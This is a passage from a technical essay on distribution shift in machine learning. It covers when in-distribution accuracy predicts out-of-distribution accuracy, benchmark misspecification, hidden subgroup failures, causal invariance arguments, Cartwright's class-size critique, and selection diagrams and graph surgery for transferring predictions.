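$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

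For 100,000 dimensions, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, this is 0.004 at 95% probability, which amounts to less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

The proof needs $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifier. If the change lies along directions that the classifier uses, the last term need not be small, and models that rely on those directions to different degrees will deviate from the line by different amounts. Shortcut failures result from this kind of change. For example, a classifier learns to give weight to a green background because it predicts "cow" in the training data, and the new environment then alters the link between green backgrounds and cows.

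The linear relationship can also break down when the added noise has a different pattern of variation from the data. Suppose one clue has a weak signal but so little noise that it is still useful, while another has a strong signal and a lot of noise. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction ruins the first clue and barely affects the second, so how much accuracy a model loses depends on which clue it uses. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

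### Do the benchmarks contain the problem?

The straight lines seem hard to reconcile with the shortcut failures in wildlife photographs and chest X-rays. If models often rely on associations that reverse elsewhere, the models that exploit them best should have high held-out accuracy and low out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the lines appear because most benchmarks never test reliance on such associations. Domain generalisation means training on several environments to predict well in an unseen one. They call such a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the new environment.

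An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that for a test to be useful, the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new environment or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

A Gaussian model with two clues shows how far is enough. Let the stable clue have signal $a$ in both environments, and let the spurious clue have signal $b$ in training and $b'$ in the new environment. Each clue has independent noise with variance 1. The classifier with the best held-out accuracy weights the clues by $a$ and $b$. On the probit scale its accuracy is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ in training and $(a^2+bb')/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ in the new environment. A classifier that uses only the stable clue scores $a$ in both. The stable classifier therefore wins in the new environment exactly when

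$$b' < \frac{a}{b}\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2} - a\right)$$

With $a = b = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.41, so the spurious clue must lose more than half of its strength but does not have to reverse.

| Strength of the spurious clue, $b'$ | Accuracy using both clues | Accuracy using the stable clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

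On a benchmark where the clue weakens to 0.7, accuracy would drop, but the model that relies most on the clue would still score highest.

Models between these two extremes trace a curve rather than a line. When $b' = 0.2$, the best classifier in the new environment gives the spurious clue a fifth of the weight of the stable one. It scores 88.0% on held-out data and 84.6% in the new environment. As held-out accuracy rises from 84.1% to 88.0%, accuracy in the new environment rises slightly, but it falls as held-out accuracy rises further to 92.1%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations bend the line into a moon shape. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the two accuracies were negatively related in several real datasets. They warn that in these cases, researchers who choose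 models by held-out accuracy will miss the ones that do best elsewhere.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that the line disappears when their condition holds, so a benchmark that shows the line fails the test. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) that the team audited datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and that most showed the line.

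Some of the correlations come from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a partly different team, which trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. On the probit scale, the correlation between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 for Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues; 0.86 for a set of chest X-rays from several hospital systems; and 0.81 for PACS, which tests models on sketches after training them on photographs, paintings and cartoons. All three datasets fail the test, while Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits whose colours change their relation to the labels, passes by design. Real datasets that pass are rare, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

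These correlations are weaker than they may seem next to those of Miller and colleagues. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.66, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.09. By that standard, even Camelyon17 is on the line in their experiments, although Miller and colleagues had found no precise trend for it. The absence of a line also does not show that a benchmark passes, because a small or repetitive test set can scatter the points even when there is no shortcut.

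Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations can also mislead. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared eight of them, mostly by measuring how accurate 22 training methods were on the group each method handled worst. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background tends to match the kind of bird, was second worst on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings.

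To find out why, Bell and colleagues trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the second model made the correct labels for the worst group. The result was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but apparently not of NICO++, so an average over the two is hard to interpret. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure their own data in the same way and trust the benchmark with the closest value.

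### When the average hides a subgroup

Another reading of the straight lines is that an association perhaps should not be called spurious if it still helps on average in hospitals or places the model has never seen. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues consider this reading and reply that an average can hide harm to some of the people it covers.

In an invented example, model A has higher held-out accuracy than model B. On 700 ordinary photographs from a new place, A gets 90% right and B gets 75%. On 300 unusual photographs from the same place, A gets 40% right and B gets 55%. A is still more accurate overall, at 75% to 69%, although B is more accurate on the unusual photographs, which make up 30% of the total.

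Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. It records which new examples each model classifies correctly, then looks for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with held-out accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or below.

| Dataset | New examples | Largest subset with a negative slope | Share |
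|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was −0.60 on the chest X-ray subset and 0.86 on the full set. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The photographs left out were more like the training images, with the animal in the centre in daylight.

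A search for negative slopes can find them in noise, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. The slopes remained negative, though they were weaker when the search and the test used different families of network, which suggests that different designs learn partly different shortcuts. Random subsets kept the positive slope of the full data, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a slope near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the negative slopes.

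The evidence that shortcuts are responsible is less direct. OODSelect chooses examples by how models perform on them, without identifying what the models relied on. Wrong labels could also create a negative slope, because a model that correctly reads a mislabelled scan is marked wrong. The selected X-rays did differ from the rest in recorded ways, including the patients' sex and race and the presence of medical devices. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

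Checking the subgroups listed in the records may not be enough. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial marks to real images and treated one as unknown. Comparing groups by the known mark revealed a gap in performance but missed a much larger gap caused by the unknown one. An automatic search for subgroups found the larger gap without information about either mark.

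### What a developer can infer

If the new data resemble the training data but are somewhat harder, the model with clearly higher held-out accuracy will probably also be more accurate on the new data. Results from earlier models tested under the same kind of shift can help estimate how much accuracy it will lose. Even then, a lead of half a point is weak evidence that a model is better, as the top of the ImageNet ranking showed. If the change may weaken a shortcut, as a new hospital or treatment policy can, neither a model's held-out accuracy nor its ranking can be relied on without a test on new data.

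Researchers have proposed several methods for predicting out-of-distribution accuracy without new labels. Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when out-of-distribution accuracy plotted against held-out accuracy falls on a line, the rate at which two neural networks agree follows the same line. A developer can therefore estimate accuracy by measuring agreement on unlabelled data. But *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that agreement overstates accuracy when there is a spurious correlation, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares nine such methods and finds that most do well on artificial image corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

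Other measurements may help distinguish models with similar scores. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) rates how well the steps in a model's reasoning match what is visible. When two models were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, the one with the better rating lost 4% to 7% less on new data. The study covered only eight models.

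Labelling a sample from the new environment is more dependable. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 randomly chosen examples give a model's accuracy there to within 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, enough to detect a drop like the one on ImageNet. Comparing two models can take fewer labels, because only the examples on which they disagree need labelling. Suppose two models give different yes-or-no answers for 100 of 2,000 new patients, and the first is right on 65 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 0.5% of the time. Subgroups need their own samples, since a group that makes up a tenth of the 500 examples contributes only 50, which widens the margin for its accuracy to 19 points.

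## Why should causal relations hold when the data change?

A developer can label a sample from a new environment only once that environment exists and has produced data. Anyone who has to choose a model before then needs a reason to expect some relation between inputs and target to survive the change. Causal inference offers the following argument:

1. The joint distribution of the data is a product of mechanisms. Each variable has one, which sets how it depends on its direct causes.
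2. A change of environment usually alters only a few of these mechanisms.
3. The distribution of the target given its causal parents therefore stays the same, unless the change alters the target's own mechanism.

### One mechanism per variable

For the clinic, whose causal graph is smoking → disease → cough, the product is

$$P(S, D, C) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(C \mid D)$$

Probability theory alone would allow the last factor to depend on smoking as well. Leaving smoking out relies on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects.

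The same distribution also factors in the reverse order, as $P(C)\,P(D \mid C)\,P(S \mid D)$. The two products are equal at any single clinic. At the second clinic, where fewer patients smoke and nothing else is different, only $P(S)$ changes in the causal order, but all three factors generally change in the reverse order.

| Order | Quantity | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Patients who smoke | 50% | 10% |
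| Causal | Smokers with the disease | 20% | 20% |
| Causal | Non-smokers with the disease | 2% | 2% |
| Causal | Sick patients who cough | 80% | 80% |
| Causal | Healthy patients who cough | 5% | 5% |
| Reverse | Patients who cough | 13.25% | 7.85% |
| Reverse | Coughing patients with the disease | 66% | 39% |
| Reverse | Other patients with the disease | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Reverse | Sick patients who smoke | 91% | 53% |
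| Reverse | Healthy patients who smoke | 45% | 8% |

One of the five numbers changes in the causal order, and all five change in the reverse order.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a general assumption, the independence of mechanism and input. Under this assumption, the mechanism that produces an effect from its cause contains no information about the cause's distribution, and vice versa. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too, though the cause and effect themselves are still related. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may be much the same in two species even though their genetic sequences differ. They argue that the assumption is plausible for mechanisms of nature but don't try to prove it.

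The third step follows almost by definition. Suppose the target follows the rule $Y \leftarrow f(X_{\text{parents}}, \varepsilon)$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of the parents. If $f$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ are the same in every environment, then the distribution of $Y$ given its parents is also the same. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial. All the difficulty is in the conditions, which are that the environment must not act directly on the target or change the mechanism that connects the inputs to it.

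Other sets of inputs can be stable too. A smoker who coughs has an 80% chance of disease at both clinics, so a model that uses smoking and cough together would also have stayed accurate after the move. But if the second clinic gave everyone cough medicine, the same model would predict a 5% risk for every smoker when the true risk was 20%. The causal parents differ in that their relation to the target holds when any mechanism other than the target's own changes.

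### Haavelmo's autonomous relations

Economists made this argument long before machine-learning researchers did. Bühlmann traces the link between causes and invariance to Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who wrote about it in the 1940s.

Haavelmo asked readers to imagine testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could give a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. But the relation might break down as soon as any part of the car changed, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold for each part. Borrowing a term from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it would survive changes elsewhere in the system.

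Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence. The throttle relation might hold for years if nobody touched the car, and more test runs on the same road would confirm it more precisely, much as a larger held-out set does for a model. But those runs would not show what would happen after a repair. He concluded that finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition about how the system works.

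Lopez-Paz has recently applied a similar idea to language models. He argues that we should test whether a statement is true by checking whether it holds up across changes of perspective and environment, because a falsehood that people repeat often enough becomes highly probable in the training text.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues worked out what independent mechanisms imply for machine learning. They distinguished causal learning, where the inputs cause the target, from anti-causal learning, where the target causes the inputs. Recognizing handwritten digits is anti-causal because a person's decision to write a 7 produces the image. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), this line of work began with the idea that classifiers should inherit the stability of causal mechanisms. The researchers then noticed that many classifiers were predicting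 causes from effects.

In the anti-causal case, $P(X \mid Y)$ is stable, which here describes how people write each digit. A classifier estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, which also depends on how common each digit is, so label shift can cause errors, as it did in the clinic's cough model.

When the inputs cause the output, a change in the distribution of the inputs should not change $P(Y \mid X)$, but a fitted model may still fail. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that training on limited data may favour a simple function that fits well where the inputs were common and badly where they were rare. For example, a straight line may describe a drug's effect at the usual doses but be far off at high ones, even if the drug acts in the same way on everyone.

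The independence assumption also led to a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set to improve the estimate of $P(X)$. The extra inputs should not help in causal learning, because there $P(X)$ carries no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, but they can help in anti-causal learning. For example, images of digits tend to form clusters, and images in the same cluster probably show the same digit. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in the results of three earlier studies. This evidence for independent mechanisms is indirect, because the comparison did not test whether a relation holds when the environment changes.

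### The lowest worst-case error

If the target's mechanism stays fixed and anything may happen to the inputs, then the causal predictor is optimal in a precise sense. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove this for any set of inputs $X_S$ whose relation to the target is invariant, and under the conditions above the causal parents are such a set. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution that has the same $P(Y \mid X_S)$ as the training data. Then the predictor $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ solves

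$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

In words, no predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over $\mathcal{Q}$. Results of this form are called minimax theorems.

To compare $f^*$ with any other predictor $f$, the proof takes a distribution $Q$ from $\mathcal{Q}$ and constructs a new one. It keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ and makes all the other inputs independent of both. The new distribution is also in $\mathcal{Q}$, because $P(Y \mid X_S)$ hasn't changed. The other inputs now carry no information about $Y$, so $f$ can do no better than $f^*$, which has the same error as it had under $Q$. The worst-case error of $f$ over $\mathcal{Q}$ is therefore at least as large as that of $f^*$.

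The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is so large that it includes a world in which coughing has nothing to do with lung disease and one in which only healthy people cough. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) test causal features on tabular data. They accept the theorem but question how often real environments meet its assumptions, and they note that under mild interventions, other predictors can have a much lower error than the causal one.

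### What the protection costs

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that brought this kind of invariance to neural networks, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has the same shape as the clinic's graph, with one cause and one effect of the target:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_3$$

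Let the three noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares on both inputs gives each a weight of one half. The prediction error is then

$$Y - \tfrac{1}{2}(X_1 + X_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)$$

and its mean square is 0.5. The causal predictor uses $X_1$ alone with a weight of 1. Its error is $\varepsilon_2$, with a mean square of 1, so it does twice as badly on held-out data. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out error would reject the one that matches the true mechanism.

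Suppose the environment changes while both predictors keep their weights. If the variance of the noise in $X_2$ changes from 1 to $v$, the two-input predictor's error becomes $(1+v)/4$, which is below 1 as long as $v$ is less than 3. If $X_2$ instead becomes independent of $Y$, with mean 0 and variance $V$, the error is $1.25 + V/4$.

| New environment | Error with both inputs | Error with $X_1$ alone |
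|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 1 |
| $X_1$ varies 100 times as much | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise in $X_2$ has variance 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Noise in $X_2$ has variance 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in $X_2$ has variance 9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $X_2$ unrelated to $Y$, same variance as before | 2 | 1 |
| $X_2$ unrelated to $Y$, variance 100 | 26.25 | 1 |

No change in $X_1$, however large, harms either predictor, and the two-input predictor remains more accurate after a moderate loss of quality in $X_2$. The causal predictor's error is 0.5 higher than the two-input predictor's when nothing goes wrong, but it is lower when the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ weakens badly or breaks.

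Whether the causal predictor is the better choice depends on how likely a break is and how bad it would be. If the only possibilities are no change and the change in the last row of the table, the causal predictor has the lower average error once the chance of a break exceeds about 2%. If the worst that can happen is that $X_2$ loses its connection to $Y$ but keeps its old variance, the chance has to exceed one in three.

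Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors, in a model where the strength of the link from $Y$ to its effect varies at random between environments. If it varies enough, the causal predictor does better on average than least squares on the pooled training data. In the example above, let $X_2 \leftarrow cY + \varepsilon_3$, where $c$ has mean 1 and variance $s^2$ across environments. A two-input model fitted where $c = 1$ has an average error of $(1 + s^2)/2$ in new environments, which is larger than the error of 1 from using $X_1$ alone when $s^2 > 1$. The causal predictor's advantage depends on having few training environments. With very many, drawn at random from the same distribution as the new ones, pooled least squares would minimise the average error directly and do at least as well as $X_1$ alone.

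*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes least squares and the causal coefficient as the ends of a spectrum. Least squares is best if the new data come from the training distribution, and the causal coefficient is best if interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong. Developers can also use a method between the two, such as anchor regression, which minimises the worst-case error over interventions up to a chosen strength (*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, 2021).

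### When a parent is missing

The minimax argument assumes the inputs include all the causal parents, but few datasets do. Suppose asbestos also causes the clinic's lung disease and nobody recorded who had been exposed. Among smokers, 15% of the unexposed and 40% of the exposed get the disease. If a fifth of the smokers at the first clinic were exposed, 20% of its smokers would get the disease, as before. At a clinic near a shipyard where three fifths were exposed, 30% would. The disease works the same way at both clinics, but the relation a model can learn from smoking alone differs.

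A missing parent that also affects the inputs is a bigger problem, because the causal coefficient then no longer gives the best predictor, even among predictors that use the right inputs. Let a hidden variable $H$ have variance 1, and let $X \leftarrow H + \varepsilon_1$ and $Y \leftarrow X + H + \varepsilon_2$, again with noise of variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1 and gives an error of 2. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.5 and an error of 1.5, because a high $X$ indicates a high $H$. If someone now sets $X$ independently of $H$, keeping its variance at 2, $X$ no longer indicates $H$. The least-squares error rises to 2.5, while the causal error stays at 2.

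The causal predictor did better here because the intervention removed the confounding. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that the causal function has the lowest worst-case error if every intervention considered removes the confounding. In linear models, this is also true if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. Under weaker shifts that leave the confounding in place, another predictor may have a lower worst-case error, but the strength of the confounding limits how much it can differ from the causal function.

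The guarantee fits deliberate interventions, such as a change in treatment policy, better than it fits most moves from one site to another. A hospital that buys a new scanner or draws patients from a new district has probably not removed any confounding.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

The definition of sepsis changed between Epic's development data and the Michigan validation, so no choice of inputs would have kept their relation to the label fixed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that a developer can test whether a relation is the same across the training environments but cannot use those data to test whether it will hold in the next one. They think no useful guarantee about an unseen environment is possible without some assumption that the relation will carry over.

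When the target's mechanism changes, the causal predictor can be the more fragile of the two. In the three-variable example, let the rule for the target become $Y \leftarrow bX_1 + \varepsilon_2$, where $b$ was 1 in training. The errors are

$$\text{both inputs: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(b-1)^2 \qquad\qquad X_1 \text{ alone: } 1 + (b-1)^2$$

If $X_1$ stops affecting $Y$, so that $b = 0$, the error is 0.75 for the two-input predictor and 2 for the predictor that uses only $X_1$. If the effect reverses, the errors are 1.5 and 5. The two-input predictor has the smaller error for every value of $b$ because $X_2$ still responds to $Y$. Similarly, if a new strain made a disease common among people with none of the usual risk factors, a model that used symptoms would detect many of the cases, and a model that used only risk factors would miss them.

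This advantage requires the effect to depend on the target in the same way as before. A cough depends on the illness, so it would not reveal a change that affected only how doctors label the illness.

The causal predictor therefore protects against changes in the effects of the target, but not against changes in the target itself. Someone has to judge which kind of change is more likely, and the training data may contain no examples of either.

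### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects more generally that causal relations themselves often hold only locally. Her best-known example is class size. In Tennessee's STAR trial, researchers randomly assigned around 7,000 children in 79 schools to classes of 13 to 17 or to classes of 22 to 25, with or without an extra aide. Children in the small classes did better in reading and mathematics. California responded with a 1996 law that cut classes in the early grades from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year. Cartwright writes in *Will Your Policy Work?* that the change generally failed to improve results and sometimes made them worse.

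Cartwright blames missing support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to work. Smaller classes require more teachers and more rooms. Tennessee had enough of both for its trial, but California suddenly needed 18,400 more teachers. It hired many who were poorly qualified, and schools took space from other activities that help children learn.

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) expresses the point as an equation, $Y = a + bX + W$, where $X$ is the policy and $W$ is the contribution of other causes. The coefficient $b$ varies with the support factors. A randomised trial estimates the average of $b$ in the trial population, and that average holds elsewhere only if the support factors are similarly distributed there. Cartwright calls causal principles of this kind "both local and fragile". They are local because they depend on an underlying arrangement that may not exist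 elsewhere. Her example is three toasters on sale in Oxford that do the same job but presumably have different insides. The principles are fragile because acting on one can disturb the arrangement that made it true.

The evidence from California is mixed. Jepsen and Rivkin (2002), in *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, compared changes in class size within the same schools. They found that, other things equal, smaller classes raised third-grade scores, particularly for poorer pupils. But average teacher quality seems to have fallen in schools with mostly black pupils, which offset part, and in some cases all, of the gain. Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, adds that the official evaluation was inconclusive because the state introduced the policy so fast that too few schools with large classes remained for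 comparison.

On Jepsen and Rivkin's account, the direct effect of class size did carry over from Tennessee, but teacher quality, another causal parent of test scores, changed. A defender of the causal argument can therefore reply that the relation between scores and all their causal parents may have been the same in both states. This makes Cartwright's example a case of the missing-parent problem.

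The reply preserves the principle but gives up much of its practical value, because nobody has a complete list of the causal parents of a test score. Joyce and Cartwright (2018), in *Meeting Our Standards for Educational Justice*, list eight support factors for something as simple as practice quizzes, including study time, motivation and feedback with the correct answers, and say that no such list can be complete. Florida also reduced class sizes after 2002 without raising scores, and inexperienced teachers do not appear to have been the reason there.

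California's class-size law also violated the premise that a change alters only a few mechanisms. Besides changing class size, it created a sudden demand for teachers, which changed who was teaching. Thompson argues that such side effects should be easier to foresee than existing differences between two places, because the people planning a policy know how they intend to carry it out.

Recording more variables would not always have solved the problem. If Tennessee had enough good teachers throughout its trial, even perfect records of teacher quality would have shown little about what happens in a shortage. A model can learn how the target depends on a causal parent only over the range of values that parent took in the data.

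## What can be done when the causal structure is known?

People who plan a change can often foresee which mechanisms it will disturb, as Thompson argued about California's smaller classes. Hospital staff may know that another hospital prescribes differently or has different scanners. In several methods that use such knowledge, experts draw a causal graph and mark the mechanisms they expect to differ. They can then work out, before anyone has collected data in the new environment, which relations should carry over.

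### Marking the mechanisms that differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) use selection diagrams in *External Validity*. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes labelled $S$. An arrow from $S$ to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the two environments. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim, because it means that the mechanism is the same in both.

For the clinics that differ only in how many patients smoke, the diagram is

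$S$ → smoking → disease → cough

The relation between some inputs and the target carries over if those inputs block every path from $S$ to the target. Smoking blocks the only path here, so a smoker's risk is the same at both clinics. Cough alone leaves the path open, which is why a coughing patient's risk fell from 66% to 39%.

If the clinics instead differ in their use of cough medicine, $S$ points to cough. A model should then not use cough as an input, even together with smoking. Disease and medicine policy both affect coughing, and knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. A patient who does not cough may be healthy or may have taken the medicine, and which explanation is more likely depends on the clinic.

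### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim developed these diagrams to transfer causal effects rather than predictions. In their main example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where they can only observe people. New Yorkers are older, and age affects recovery. The diagram has one selection node, which points to age.

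Let $x$ be the treatment, $y$ recovery and $z$ age. An asterisk marks New York, and conditioning on $s^*$ means considering the New York population. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= P(y \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\,P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line splits the population by age. The third drops $s^*$ from the first factor, because no open path leads from $S$ to recovery once age is known and the researchers have set the treatment. The fourth holds because treatment does not change anyone's age. The first factor of the result comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population statistics.

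Suppose that 70% of people in Los Angeles and 40% in New York are young, and that treatment raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% among the young and from 45% to 50% among the old. The overall recovery rate in Los Angeles is then 71% with treatment and 55.5% without, a benefit of 15.5 percentage points. The formula gives 62% and 51% for New York, a benefit of only 11 points.

The same reweighting can be a mistake if $z$ is something else. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and skills have no effect on recovery but tend to be better in older people. In Los Angeles, 90% of the old and 20% of the young have good skills, so 41% of the population does, compared with 69% in New York. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and young New Yorkers learn earlier, the recovery rate with treatment is 71% in both, but reweighting the trial by language skills would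 give 66%.

If New Yorkers were older instead, the Los Angeles figure would need adjustment. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from the recorded data when nobody has measured age. They have to choose the formula using knowledge of why the cities differ.

Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, provides a general test for harder diagrams. An effect is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression in which $S$ appears only in terms without a $do$. Researchers can estimate those terms by observing the new population and take the rest from the trial. Bareinboim and Pearl later proved that causal effects that fail this test are not transportable, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether an effect is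 transportable in any selection diagram.

### Graph surgery

For prediction, a developer can search the diagram for a set of inputs that blocks every path from $S$. Sometimes no useful set exists. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Prescription policy differs between hospitals, so $S$ points to aspirin.

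Aspirin use indicates smoking, but how strongly depends on the hospital. Leaving aspirin out does not solve the problem, because pain depends on aspirin and therefore on the hospital's policy. The only stable set of inputs is the empty set, which yields the same predicted risk for every patient.

Graph surgery removes the unstable mechanism instead of the input. It treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it, which deletes the arrows into aspirin and keeps aspirin's effect on pain. The predictor becomes

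$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin})$$

Neither factor on the right involves prescription policy, and a developer can estimate both from the training data.

In a hypothetical example, half of the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, or 10% of patients overall. Among people with cancer, 80% have chest pain without aspirin and 60% have it with aspirin. Among people without cancer, the figures are 20% and 5%. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while a new hospital gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. The table shows the risk of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and still has chest pain.

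| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 68% | 40% |
| Ordinary model | 68% | 68% |
| Model without inputs | 10% | 10% |
| Graph surgery | 57% | 57% |

The surgery estimate is the same everywhere, but it is not correct at either hospital. It would be exactly right at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking. It is less accurate than the ordinary model at the training hospital, but at the new one it is 17 points too high, compared with 28 for the ordinary model.

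When some variables are hidden, the training data do not always determine an intervention's effect. The full algorithm therefore tries every subset of the remaining inputs, keeps those for which a formula exists, and picks the one with the best held-out score. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns only stable predictors and that, if it finds none, no stable predictor of this kind exists. The algorithm can also work when the target's own mechanism varies, where choosing inputs alone cannot give a stable predictor.

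In their simulations, ordinary least squares had a lower error than surgery near the training environments and a much higher one far from them. They also tested surgery on real data by predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using a graph they proposed themselves. For each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts of limited strength, was best or tied for best in the other five. Averaged over the eight tests, the mean squared error was 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for least squares and 34.7 for surgery. A change of season may be too mild a shift for surgery's protection to help, or the graph may have been wrong.

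### Is the text a cause or an effect?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, need only a coarse causal graph for text and images, which do not come as a list of variables to place in a graph. The paper starts from stress tests, in which a developer changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not alter a restaurant review's predicted sentiment.

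Let $Z$ be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been had $Z$ been $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z))$ is the same for every value of $z$. Nobody can observe the same naturally written text under different values of $Z$, so a developer cannot train for this property directly. But a counterfactually invariant predictor must also satisfy a statistical independence condition in ordinary data, and the direction of the causal arrow determines which one.

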